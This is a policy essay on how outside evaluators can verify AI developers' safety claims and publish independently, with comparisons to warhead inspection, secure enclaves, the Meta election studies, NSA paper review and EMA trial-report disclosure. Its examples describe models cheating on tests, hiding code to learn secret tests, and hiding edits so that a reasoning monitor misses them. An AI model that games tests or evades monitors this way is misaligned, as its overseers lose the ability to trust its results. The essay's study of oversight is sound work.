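Nuclear inspectors face an even harder version of this problem. To confirm that a country is dismantling a warhead, they may want to measure the radiation coming from a sealed container. But a detailed measurement could reveal how the warhead works, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids countries with nuclear weapons from helping other countries acquire them.

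An information barrier checks an object without showing anyone the measurement data. A detector sends the data to a sealed processor, which compares them with a standard that both sides have agreed on. The device then shows a green light if the object passes or a red light if it fails, and it does not keep the data.

The United Kingdom and Norway began working together on warhead verification in 2007 and jointly designed a barrier of this kind. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, the hosts, who have no nuclear weapons, played a nuclear-armed country dismantling a warhead, and British participants played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the plutonium, so the inspectors could practise without going near a real weapon. A 2010 exercise in Britain concentrated on managed access to a sensitive site.

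As the exercises showed, a green light can confirm that an object gives off the agreed type of radiation, but not that the object is a warhead or that the host has no others. The inspectors also needed seals, cameras and records to make sure that nobody swapped the container between stages.

Both sides have to trust the device too. The host worries that it secretly stores measurements, while the inspectors worry that the host has rigged it to show green. One solution is to build several identical devices and let the inspectors choose one at random to use and another to take apart. The host would keep the used one, in case it had stored anything.

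Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a secret if someone asks enough questions. Suppose a company will say only whether a training run used more or less computing power than a figure the evaluator names. With ten well-chosen questions, the evaluator could narrow the true figure to about a thousandth of the original range. The two sides should therefore agree on the questions in advance and limit how often anyone may ask them.

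### Secure enclaves for AI tests

A secure enclave could do for an AI test what an information barrier does for a warhead inspection. The enclave is a protected area of a computer chip that encrypts everything in its memory, so even the computer's owner can't read it. It also produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. A company and an evaluator can check this fingerprint before the company sends in its model and the evaluator sends in her test questions. The enclave then runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

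OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the procedure. A researcher wrote the test using mock versions of the model and data. Staff on both sides reviewed and approved the code without seeing the other side's confidential material. The enclave then received the model and data over encrypted connections and sent the results to the researcher.

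The pilot involved no real secrets. GPT-2, an openly available model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's private models, so the pilot did not test whether any of Anthropic's own models was safe. Five rows from a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's confidential tests. The researcher could also see the model's full architecture, which a company would often want to hide.

It did show how people from two organisations might approve a test together. With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, including 71 seconds to transfer the material, run the test and return the results. Trask and colleagues concluded that future work should focus on shortening the approval process. A real test would need more code, more lawyers and probably much longer discussions.

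OpenMined, a nonprofit, acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the 2024 pilot missed the main milestone because neither side was protecting an actual secret. Google DeepMind announced a more realistic trial in August 2026. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small proprietary model, with unpublished questions from MLCommons, a group that develops AI benchmarks. The questions covered subjects such as cyberattacks, self-harm and weapons, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own private questions about harmful content.

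*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the questions. Evaluators therefore don't have to rely on Google to keep its promise not to train on their questions, which it might break by accident.

Outsiders still had to trust Google more than the design intended. An enclave normally protects its users from the cloud provider, but here Google owned the model, provided the cloud and verified the enclave's signed report. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) also acknowledge in *Double Blind Evals* that the evaluators couldn't inspect all the code. Under the full design, each side may hide only code built from approved functions that cannot send data out. This is like covering a machine after showing inspectors that no pipe leads out of it. Google's model used proprietary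 functions that were too difficult to replace in time, and AVERI accepted the test without this safeguard.

The trial used a single graphics chip, while the largest models need many working together. In their account of the 2024 pilot, Trask and colleagues warned that the timing of messages between chips might leak information about a model, so a larger version would also need to guard against such leaks. The 2026 paper does not report how Gemini scored, so outsiders learned that the method could run but not whether the model was safe.

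An evaluator also needs to know that the enclave contains the right model. A company could submit an unusually cautious version and release another. The company could reduce this risk by publishing a hash of the weights beforehand and having the enclave check the model against it. Someone would still have to confirm that customers get the model with that hash.

### Claims that suit a yes-or-no check

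A yes-or-no check works best when both sides can write down exactly what would make the claim false. The examples below mostly concern the invented developer and its coding model.

| Claim | Suitable check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluators tested the model that the company later released | A program compares hashes of the two sets of weights | Whether the model is safe |
| The training run stayed below an agreed amount of computing power | A program adds up the usage records and reports whether the total is below the limit | Whether the records are complete |
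| The model refuses at least 95% of an evaluator's private harmful requests | An enclave runs the test and reports pass or fail | Whether other requests would get past it |
| The training system restores the original tests before it scores any task | A program edits the tests in every task and checks whether the edits survive | Whether the model can cheat in another way |
| The monitor catches at least 85% of known cheating | An enclave runs the monitor on an agreed set of transcripts | Whether it catches kinds of cheating nobody has thought of |
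| Training did not encourage the model to deceive people | None; an evaluator needs to read training data and talk to staff | How much relevant evidence the evaluator missed |
| The company investigated every serious warning sign | None; an evaluator needs to follow records across several teams | Whether staff failed to record some warnings |

The first five claims have fixed definitions, though people may have to argue about them first. For example, if the model declines a request but then gives a helpful hint, a grader could reasonably count the answer as a refusal or not. Evaluators should therefore read some of the responses before relying on the pass mark. In the Gemini trial, AVERI's staff decrypted and assessed the responses themselves, so the enclave protected the questions and the model without replacing human judgment.

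The last two claims need an open-ended investigation because an evaluator cannot list every possible problem in advance. For example, a yes-or-no test could have caught the worst flaw that METR and Redwood reported in OpenAI's monitoring only if someone had already thought to test for it.

Some tests are also too flexible for a simple enclave. Trask and colleagues note that some high-stakes evaluations require direct access to a model's weights, for instance to study what happens inside the model as it answers, or to alter its internal state and see how its behaviour changes. An enclave could run a fixed version of such a test, but researchers often decide what to measure next after seeing the last result, and they would need new approval for each change.

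Managed access gives an evaluator more than a single answer but less than full access. The hypothetical developer could hide customer data and unrelated code while letting an evaluator choose which training transcripts to read. If 30 of 1,000 transcripts show cheating and she picks 100 at random, she has about a 96% chance of seeing at least one. If only one shows cheating, she has a 10% chance of seeing it. She should therefore be able to ask for particular transcripts when something looks odd. If the developer refuses, it should have to offer another way to answer her.

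A company can also turn the results of an open-ended investigation into a routine check. Suppose the evaluator discovers that the coding model hides its edits in a configuration file. The company can add a check for that trick to an automated test and run the test on every later model inside an enclave. Outsiders would learn whether each model passed without seeing the company's code, and evaluators could spend their time looking for other tricks.

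## Who decides what is published

An evaluator who discovers that the coding model hides its edits in a configuration file still has to get that finding published. In September 2026 Dario Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters. Phrases like these can refer to at least five separate powers:

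- Choosing the question. A company that sets the scope can keep evaluators away from the training run in which its model cheated.
- Drawing the conclusion. If a model cheats on 3% of tasks, someone has to decide whether the report calls that a failure or a minor flaw.
- Removing facts. The company may cut the evidence and leave the conclusion.
- Delaying release. A finding may come out after the company has already replaced the model.
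- Blocking the report. Nobody outside learns of the finding at all.

A company can give up one of these powers and get much the same result with another. For example, a company that can't change a conclusion may still be able to remove so much of the supporting evidence that readers have no reason to believe the conclusion.

### Approval, redaction and silent exit

In 2025 OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers needed its approval to publish results from tests of its unreleased models, and that it had the final say over what went into its system cards. Testers could publish without approval only if they ran their tests independently on a model OpenAI had already released.

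METR worked under similar terms when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR states at the top of its post that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve it. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that the reviewers would check for confidential information and not interfere with METR's conclusions about risk, and METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

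The post that OpenAI approved included unflattering results. METR had detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests. The cheating also made METR's main measurement unreliable. METR estimates how long a skilled person would need to complete tasks that a model fails half the time. The estimate for Sol was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

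OpenAI evidently tolerated some embarrassment. However, METR also concluded that Sol did not reach OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement, and found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported the bad behaviour. The case doesn't show how OpenAI would have responded to a conclusion that threatened the model's release.

METR had more freedom in its Frontier Risk Report on four companies. It first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report that did not need their approval. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits to improve accuracy or add information.

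The companies could still remove or anonymise any non-public fact about themselves. METR responded with a redaction statement, in which it said that no company had removed anything important to the report's conclusions unless the report noted otherwise. It didn't list the smaller cuts, though it acknowledged that they included interesting details that supported its main claims. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment about what was important. They have some reason to, because in its later review of AI research at Anthropic, METR stated that some of the findings behind its conclusions were missing from the public version.

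The companies' right to leave silently was a bigger weakness. No company could block the Frontier Risk Report, but a company could have kept a damaging conclusion about itself out of the report by leaving.

It can be hard to separate editing a report from drawing its conclusions. METR and Redwood Research told Reuters that they had changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face incident in response to OpenAI's feedback. Some of those changes may have improved the report, but emphasis affects how worried a reader is even if every finding stays in. An evaluator could address this by publishing the company's comments alongside the report.

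The investigators also nearly missed some of the evidence. Reuters reports that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. A statement about redactions covers only what a company removed from a report, so it would not disclose evidence that the company never showed the evaluator.

### The October negotiations

Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. That was less than a month after Amodei's promise. By 8 October, according to one person, the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have moved on. A week later Anthropic announced its agreement with METR.

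Anthropic replied that "significant control" did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI replied that it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

These replies don't necessarily contradict Reuters' sources. Anthropic still reserves the right to approve reports by firms new to it, and OpenAI could redact a lot of evidence without approving a full text. The sources were anonymous and the draft contracts are private, so outsiders can't tell how far each company's position changed or whether press attention affected it.

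By then more than 200 researchers had signed the open letter on evaluators' independence. They asked for independent control of findings and for protection from retaliation.

### What Apollo and Transluce may publish

OpenAI's November 2026 agreements put some of these terms in writing. The table draws on Transluce's announcement and on the passages thezvi quotes from Apollo's announcement. A dash marks a term missing from those passages.

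| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Planned publications | One report on training incentives; another on tests, internal use and whether monitors could detect subversion | A report on released models only |
| Who controls the conclusions | Apollo | Transluce |
| What OpenAI may ask to remove | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
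| What the evaluator may say about removals | How they affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |
| Facts learned from staff conversations | Apollo may publish them only if OpenAI formally confirms them or Apollo can establish them independently | — |
| Who gets the unredacted findings | — | The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
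| Where disagreements go | — | OpenAI's contact person, then its executives and the committee; Transluce can also go to the committee directly |

Apollo's terms don't allow a finding to be redacted because it is unfavourable, but an unfavourable finding can also be confidential. Apollo's right to explain how redactions affected its conclusions is therefore more valuable than this rule. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency", meaning that it can publish the conditions and limits of its work, including what OpenAI refused or removed. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes OpenAI's agreement to this as an essential part of the pilot. However, an explanation can't replace the missing evidence, and Apollo may have to keep it vague to avoid revealing confidential information.

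Under the rule on conversations, an evaluator can ask the company for an attestation, a formal statement confirming something the evaluator learned informally. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo over lunch that her team trained away a warning sign. Apollo can look for proof in the training records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

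Such a rule is reasonable because employees sometimes repeat rumours or misremember. But if OpenAI refuses, readers won't know whether the claim was false, secret or embarrassing. OpenAI also learns from the request that somebody talked. If only three people knew about the warning sign, OpenAI could probably guess who it was. Apollo can protect the engineer by finding the records first, provided it has access to them. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will get relevant code, datasets and results from reinforcement learning, including the rewards the model received.

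Transluce faces a stricter limit, since it can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are probably the models outsiders know least about. OpenAI has a reasonable commercial motive for this, because rivals could learn from a result how capable an unreleased model is. That motive mostly disappears once the model is released, but Transluce doesn't say whether it could then publish what it had found.

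The board committee will see everything, so findings on internal models can still lead to action. Directors can question executives and press for a delay, which readers of a public report cannot do. For those models, though, Transluce will work much like an internal auditor, and the public won't know whether the committee acted on the findings.

For evidence that evaluators never see, Transluce's disclosure plan is better than a redaction statement. Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It will also describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, so readers should be able to compare them with those of other evaluations.

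If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about a redaction, the appeal stays within OpenAI and its parent foundation. The committee that hears it is independent of management, but its members oversee the company whose secrets are at stake. The published terms do not mention an outside arbitrator.

OpenAI can also delay findings. The principles it published in September would give developers time to fix problems before publication, as Constantin reports, and its November protocols include "responsible disclosure periods". A delay makes sense if a report describes a hole in a monitor. It is harder to justify if the report describes a model that deceives people, because engineers might need months to retrain the model and might not succeed. Google's Project Zero, which looks for software flaws, normally gives a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw, then publishes even if the vendor hasn't done so. A deadline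 like that lets a company delay a report but not block it by never finishing the repair.

OpenAI has given up the least control over which questions the assessors investigate. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that the company has the final say on much of what they investigate and gives each assessor different terms. Different terms can be useful in a pilot if the organisers compare how well they work. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October think, according to thezvi, that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants.

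The choice of question may already have caused trouble in Apollo's pilot with OpenAI. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 4 December 2026) reported Apollo's claim that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale, Sydney Von Arx's group, said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. EconoTimes is a minor outlet, and other reporting has not confirmed the story, which may describe only the limits Apollo announced in November.

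### The 2020 election studies at Meta

Social scientists have already tried to publish independent findings from inside a technology company. In August 2020 Facebook, now called Meta, announced a large study of how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's American presidential election. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led a team of 17 outside academics, who worked with Meta's own researchers. Meta covered the research costs, but the academics took no payment from the company.

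Meta gave up more control over the findings than OpenAI has. The academics who led each paper had the final say on the analysis and the text. Meta could object if a paper would violate someone's privacy or the company's legal obligations, but it had agreed not to block a paper because of its results. The team also registered its plans before analysing the data, so anyone could compare a paper with the plan and question a missing result.

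Meta kept control of the raw data, however. Its employees handled the records of individual users, and the outside academics relied on them to prepare the data correctly. This reliance was risky. In 2021 Facebook apologised to academics in a separate project because a dataset it had given them left out about half of its American users. For the election studies, Meta later put data with users' identities removed in an archive at the University of Michigan, where other researchers could apply to use them.

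The first four papers came out in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. Three described experiments on users who had agreed to take part, each lasting about three months around the election:

- Some users saw posts in chronological order instead of the order chosen by Meta's algorithm. They spent less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content.
- Some Facebook users no longer saw posts that other people had reshared. They saw less political news and knew less about the news.
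- Some Facebook users saw about a third less content from sources that shared their politics.

None of these changes measurably affected how polarised people were. The fourth paper used data on about 208 million American Facebook users and found that liberals and conservatives saw very different political news, and that most stories rated false by fact-checkers had mainly conservative audiences.

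The academics controlled the papers but not how Meta summarised them. Meta presented the results as further evidence that its platforms do not by themselves cause harmful polarisation. Some of the outside researchers thought that went too far, since a three-month experiment on individual users cannot show what years of social media have done to a whole country.

Meta and the academics had also let an observer follow the project. Michael Wagner, a communication researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, published his assessment in *Science* along with the first papers. He thought the work was rigorous and ethical but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and did not recommend it as a model for future collaborations. The academics could decide how to answer a question, but they depended on Meta's staff to tell them what data existed and what was feasible. Wagner also thought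 that Meta's priorities influenced which work got done first.

The researchers defended the project by pointing out that they had the final say over the papers, had registered their plans in advance and were not paid. They also argued, correctly, that nobody could have run these experiments without Meta's help. Their defence is strong on who drew the conclusions and who could block a paper. It is weaker on Wagner's main criticism, which was about who chose the questions, because preregistration does not help with questions that nobody knew to ask.

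Writing in *Science* in 2024, Chhandak Bagchi, Przemyslaw Grabowicz and colleagues challenged the findings, pointing out that Meta had made emergency changes to Facebook's news feed around the election, while the experiments were running. They estimated that the share of misinformation in what users viewed had fallen by at least 24%. The ordinary feed in the study may therefore have contained less misinformation than usual, which would make Meta's algorithm look better relative to the chronological feed.

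The original researchers replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm as it worked at the time, and had warned that the results might differ in other circumstances. Meta had also announced some of the emergency measures publicly. *Science* published the exchange and did not retract the paper. The experiment may well have been sound, but readers needed to know about the changes to judge how widely its results applied.

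An AI company could cause the same confusion by updating a monitor during an assessment. If it gave evaluators a dated log of every change to the systems they were studying, and let them publish at least the dates and general nature of the changes, readers could tell which version each finding applied to.

The election studies do not show whether Meta would have kept its promise not to block papers if the experiments had found that its algorithm made people more extreme. The company allowed the fourth paper to appear despite its unwelcome findings about false news, but the headline results suited Meta.

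### Voluntary review of cryptography papers

Authors had much more power in a trial involving the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government. In the late 1970s, university researchers began publishing strong encryption methods, and the agency's director, Bobby Inman, warned that some of this work could harm national security. The American Council on Education, an association of colleges and universities, set up a study group to look for a compromise.

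In 1981 the group proposed a trial in which authors would voluntarily send papers on cryptography to the NSA before publishing them. The NSA could ask an author to change, delay or withhold a paper, and would explain its reasons as far as secrecy allowed. If the author disagreed, a five-member committee would give advice. The NSA's director would choose two members, and the president's science adviser would choose the other three from a list drawn up by the president of the National Academy of Sciences. The author and the journal could still ignore the advice and publish.

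George Davida, a computer scientist in the group, dissented, arguing that the review was unnecessary and would discourage research. In 1978 the government had briefly banned him from discussing an encryption device he was trying to patent.

Researchers sent papers to the NSA during the 1980s, and it appears to have asked for changes to only a small share of them. In the best-known dispute, in 1989, the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on fast encryption software by Ralph Merkle, a Xerox researcher, and the company agreed. Someone who had received a copy for comment passed it to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet. Merkle presented the work at a public conference the following year.

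The review gradually faded, probably because authors had little reason to take part. They faced no penalty for skipping it, and researchers outside the United States could publish the same ideas. Companies also wanted encryption for their products. In the 1990s the government relied mainly on legally binding export controls to limit the spread of strong encryption.

An embedded evaluator can't refuse a redaction as easily as a cryptographer could, because the evaluator learned the company's secrets under a contract, while the cryptographer had worked out the ideas herself. If the evaluator published over the company's objection, it could sue her and end her access. But AI companies could copy the advisory committee. The NSA had chosen only a minority of its members, and the committee could judge a dispute about secrecy without publishing the secret.

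### One unfavourable finding under different terms

Suppose the hypothetical developer uses a confidential method to cut training costs. A second model shortens the coding model's written reasoning, and the developer trains the coding model on the shortened version. An engineer tells an evaluator that she suspects the shortening removes any mention of editing tests. If she is right, the coding model has learned to cheat without writing about it, and a monitor that reads its reasoning won't detect the cheating.

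The evaluator collects 100 transcripts that she knows contain cheating. The monitor flags 34 of them, whereas it used to catch 85%. This is a large fall even allowing for sampling error, which puts the current rate between about 25% and 44%. The developer has so far used the model only internally, and the shortening method is a genuine trade secret.

The table shows what could happen to this finding under terms like those above.

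| Terms | What the public could learn |
|---|---|
| METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol | Nothing, if the developer uses its right to block conclusions that rest on non-public information |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | A conclusion about AI companies in general, with a note if an important fact is missing; nothing about this developer if it leaves silently |
| Apollo's agreement | That training encouraged the model to hide its cheating, and that the developer removed some of the evidence |
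| Transluce's agreement | Nothing while the model is internal, though the board committee would read the full finding |
| Meta's election studies | The full result, if the test was in the registered plan and the developer had no valid legal objection |
| The NSA's review | Everything, if the evaluator were free to ignore the developer's request |

Apollo's terms would work reasonably well here, although the evaluator would still need evidence beyond the engineer's remark. Her own test shows that the monitor misses most of the cheating, but to publish that the shortening caused this, she would need either training records showing what the second model removed or an attestation from the developer.

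She could then protect the method by writing that a confidential change to training had taught the model to leave its cheating out of its reasoning, and that the monitor's detection rate had fallen from 85% to 34%. Rivals would learn that the developer does something unusual with reasoning, but not what the method is or how much money it saves. The developer might reasonably object that even this gives rivals a hint.

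If the developer insisted on removing the figures and the mention of training, the evaluator could still write that the report omits evidence that would make readers trust the monitor much less. This sentence would reveal almost nothing about the method, so the developer could hardly claim it as a trade secret. If the developer could remove that sentence too, the public report might look the same as one about a monitor that works.

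## What disclosure has cost companies: clinical trial reports

AI developers often object that publishing more safety evidence would help their competitors, but few have published enough for anyone to measure the loss. Drug companies made the same objection to publishing their clinical trial reports. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the European Union, began publishing these reports routinely in 2016. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) instead asked companies to volunteer.

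### What a clinical study report contains

Before a company can sell a new drug, it must test the drug on people and send regulators a clinical study report on each trial. The report describes how the company ran the trial, how well the drug worked and what side effects patients had. It comes with the protocol, which is the plan for the trial, and a statistical analysis plan, which covers how the company intended to analyse the results. Readers can compare the plans with the results to see whether the company changed its definition of success partway through. A full report also lists data on individual patients and describes what happened to those who had serious side effects.

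The reports contain much more than the articles companies publish in medical journals. In 2011 researchers reviewing flu drugs obtained 16 reports on oseltamivir (Tamiflu) from EMA. *Open data 5 years on* gives their total length as 25,453 pages, an average of almost 1,600 pages each. For *European Medicines Agency Policy 0070*, a review of how academics use such reports, researchers contacted academics who had used them in earlier studies. All who replied said they could not have done their analyses without the reports.

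Trials are the slowest and most expensive part of developing a drug, so companies wanted to keep the results to themselves. *Clinical Trial Data Transparency in the EU* (Zemła-Pacud and Lenarczyk, 2023) explains that companies feared a competitor could copy a trial report and use it to win approval in a country with weak legal protection for trial data. Competitors can also learn from the reports which laboratory methods a company uses and what it plans to develop next. Until 2010 the EMA generally refused to release the reports, and the FDA has treated nearly all of them as confidential.

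### One volunteer for the American pilot

In January 2018 the FDA announced its Clinical Data Summary Pilot, to find out whether publishing parts of clinical trial reports would help people understand why it had approved a drug. The FDA planned to include up to nine recently approved applications from companies that volunteered. For each drug's main trials, it would post the body of the report, the protocol with any amendments, and the statistical analysis plan. It would leave out the complete patient listings and the full accounts of individual patients' side effects.

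The terms gave companies little control over redactions. The FDA (2018) told them that its staff would remove trade secrets, confidential commercial information and personal details, and that companies could not check the redactions before publication. Companies could only ask in advance about types of information they were unsure of.

The pilot didn't offer companies much in return either. Citeline's *Clinical Study Disclosures Will Make Drug Reviews More Efficient* reports that FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb hoped the prospect of more efficient reviews would attract them. Industry groups warned that the FDA might release confidential commercial information by mistake, according to Pink Sheet's *Erleada Clinical Study Report Is First Release In Drug Review Transparency Pilot*.

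Janssen, the drug business of Johnson & Johnson, was the only company to take part in the FDA's transparency pilot, volunteering its prostate cancer drug Erleada. The FDA posted about 1,000 pages, according to RAPS's *FDA kicks off transparency pilot*. FDA's *New Drugs Regulatory Program Modernization* (2019) states that the agency approached the sponsors of "fewer than ten" applications and that all the others declined.

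The FDA ended the pilot on 26 March 2020. In its closing statement, the FDA blamed the cost of companies and regulators redacting often identical documents under different regional rules, and suggested a single international library that companies could choose to join. It did not mention the refusals. RAPS's *FDA ends CSR pilot* instead cites "lackluster participation" as the reason the agency had begun to lose interest the year before.

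Both explanations are plausible, since a company has good reason to decline if it must pay for extra redaction and gets little in return. Secrecy was probably not the only reason, because a company that wanted to sell the same drug throughout the EU could expect EMA to publish a similar report even if it refused the FDA.

The FDA turned to a new kind of review in which its own experts summarise the evidence, discuss the main issues together and explain the decision. Most people would find this easier to use than a 1,000-page report. But it gives them the regulator's account of the evidence, which they can't check as thoroughly without the company's report.

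The one volunteer, Johnson & Johnson, was unusual because it had already been sharing trial data through Yale University for more than three years. A company with an embarrassing trial had strong reason not to volunteer, so even if volunteers had filled all nine places, the reports might have given too favourable a picture of the industry.

AI pilots have the same problem. METR let the four developers in its early 2026 exercise veto disclosures and withdraw without an announcement. The FDA gave companies neither option. Organisers may therefore have to choose between strict terms with few volunteers and lenient terms with more. Either way, a voluntary pilot can show whether an arrangement is practical, but not what the companies that declined would have revealed.

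### Publication as the rule in Europe

EMA's Policy 0070 applies to every company that seeks EU-wide approval for a medicine within the policy's scope. The company marks what it wants to hide and justifies each redaction in a table. According to LexBlog, EMA asks in its guidance for specific reasons, and for redactions that cover particular words, figures or passages instead of whole pages. EMA then accepts or rejects each proposed redaction, and the company prepares the version for publication.

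EMA's *Clinical data publication (Policy 0070) report Oct 2016-Oct 2017* (2018) covers the first year of publication, when the agency published reports from 54 applications to approve a medicine or extend its use. Companies proposed no commercial redactions in 26 of them. They proposed 454 redactions in the other 28, and EMA accepted 24%. The accepted redactions affected 134 of 1,308,244 published pages, or about one page in 10,000.

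EMA most often rejected a redaction because the company had not justified it well enough. In 172 of the 345 rejections, one reason was that the information was already public, so companies had often not checked whether it was secret. The redactions EMA accepted mostly covered the exact composition of a product, details of laboratory methods and plans for future development.

The invented AI developer could go through the same process with its report on the coding model that edited its tests. Suppose it wants to remove three passages:

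- The model tampered in 3% of tasks. The developer argues that customers might leave if they knew. A reviewer would probably reject this, because customers have a strong interest in knowing.
- The scoring program gave credit whenever the tests passed. A reviewer could reject this too if other developers already know about the flaw, since EMA does not protect information with no innovative feature.
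- The formula that balances speed against accuracy in the model's rewards. A competitor could copy the formula, so a reviewer would probably accept this redaction.

The developer would still protect its most valuable secret, but readers would learn what went wrong and how often.

Companies removed much more to protect patients than to protect trade secrets. In 27 of the 54 applications, they cut the accounts of individual patients completely, and in 11 they removed side effects throughout the reports. Patients have a right to privacy, especially those with rare diseases, who could be identified from a few details. But these cuts make it harder to study whether a drug is safe. If an AI pilot limited only trade-secret redactions, companies might remove more for security or privacy, so the organisers should count every kind of redaction.

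Checking redactions took a lot of work. EMA helped 33 companies prepare their first submission, but 14 applications still failed its initial check and 19 failed the check of the final documents. EMA missed its target of publishing within 60 days of a decision. One company left its redactions unlocked, so readers could see the text underneath. A member of the public reported this the next day, and EMA took the documents down within a few hours.

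EFPIA, the European drug industry's trade association, suggested a cheaper approach, in which EMA would review commercial redactions only when someone requested the document. EMA rejected 76% of the redactions companies proposed in the first year, so under EFPIA's approach many unjustified redactions would have stayed in place until someone requested the document.

### The suspension and restart

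EMA suspended the policy in December 2018 because it was moving from London to Amsterdam after the Brexit vote and needed its staff for other work. According to Quigley (2023) in *Policy 0070 relaunch*, EMA made an exception for COVID-19 medicines from 2020, and its management board agreed in December 2022 to restart the policy gradually.

EMA resumed publication in September 2023 for medicines with new active substances, according to Quigley (2024) in *Clinical data publication*. Since April 2025 the policy has also covered major extensions of a medicine's use and applications that companies withdrew or EMA rejected (Kirkegaard, 2025). EMA says the suspension left a backlog of more than 1,800 applications.

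Disclosure therefore stopped for almost five years for most new medicines, although EMA had not changed its position on confidentiality. An AI pilot could fail in the same way if its budget for checking redactions is not secure. The first-year figures predate the suspension and may be out of date, because companies may now justify their proposed redactions better or EMA may judge them differently.

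### What a company has to prove

Drug companies also challenged EMA in court. In 2015 the agency decided to release a clinical study report from PTC Therapeutics and toxicology reports from MSD Animal Health, a veterinary medicine maker. It had redacted some passages, but the companies argued that it should presume the entire reports were confidential. A competitor had requested the PTC report, according to Fieldfisher's *ECJ ruling*.

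The EU's highest court ruled against both companies on 22 January 2020 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court confirms the right of access to documents contained in the*, 2020). It held that an agency may presume that a type of document is confidential, but may also examine each document individually, as EMA had done. A company that objects must identify the passages and explain how publishing them would specifically harm its commercial interests. It can't just claim that competitors might misuse the data.

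The company also has to give its reasons before the agency decides. PTC had not done so, and the court would not let it rely on witness statements it submitted afterwards. The companies argued that releasing the reports while their data was legally protected would disrupt decisions about cheaper copies of their drugs. The court replied that those would be separate decisions, and that the agency had already decided on the original drugs.

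An AI developer that wrote only that a passage "describes proprietary training methods" would probably not meet this standard. It would have to name the method and explain what a competitor could do with it. But the rulings apply to documents that an EU agency already holds, not to records that an AI developer keeps to itself.

### Letting Yale decide who sees the data

In 2014 Johnson & Johnson chose an option between keeping its trial data secret and publishing it. It partnered with the Yale Open Data Access (YODA) project, which reviews researchers' requests for the company's trial reports and de-identified data on individual patients. BioCentury's *J&J partners with Yale to vet data requests* reports that Yale makes the final decision on every request, so the company can't refuse a researcher for fear of criticism.

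Researchers must submit an analysis plan. Yale doesn't support requests for lawsuits or commercial purposes, according to the data statement in *Amivantamab plus lazertinib in osimertinib-relapsed EGFR-mutant advanced non-small cell lung cancer*, a paper on two of Janssen's cancer drugs. The data mostly come from trials that ended at least 18 months earlier.

The project had granted 117 requests by about the start of 2020, according to The Publication Plan's *Successes and challenges in data sharing* (2020). By November 2024 it had approved 433 proposals to use Johnson & Johnson's data, leading to 154 publications, according to the company's *Ten years of YODA* (2024). That is about one publication for every three approvals, though some newer projects had probably not had time to publish. Johnson & Johnson doesn't say how many requests Yale received or rejected, so its figures don't show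 how strict Yale is.

On a similar platform that several drug companies share, researchers had submitted 757 proposals by April 2024. Reviewers had approved 484, some with conditions. Only two failed because of a conflict of interest or a competitive risk.

Few companies have copied Johnson & Johnson's arrangement with Yale. Yale's project offers data from more than 500 trials, but Yale School of Public Health's *Yale University Open Data Access (YODA)* names only two current partners, Johnson & Johnson and its former consumer health business, Kenvue. Other companies may prefer the shared platform or their own systems, but most have not given Yale the final decision on who can use their data.

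AI developers could use a similar body for well-defined questions. For example, a university team might ask to read 1,000 of the coding model's old transcripts to measure how often it hid its cheating. The body could approve the plan, exclude people who work for competitors and give the team access on a secure computer. The body would be much less useful for an evaluator who doesn't yet know what she is looking for, because she could not write a precise plan.

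### How much harm followed

Studies that directly measure how much money disclosure cost companies are hard to find, so most of the evidence is indirect. It suggests that competitors read the reports. Zemła-Pacud and Lenarczyk cite research from 2013 showing that drug companies, lawyers and consultants made most of the early requests to EMA. When EMA surveyed users of its website in 2017, 62% of the 131 respondents worked in or for the drug industry. Some used the reports to check how other companies complied with the policy, but others wanted to learn what competitors were doing.

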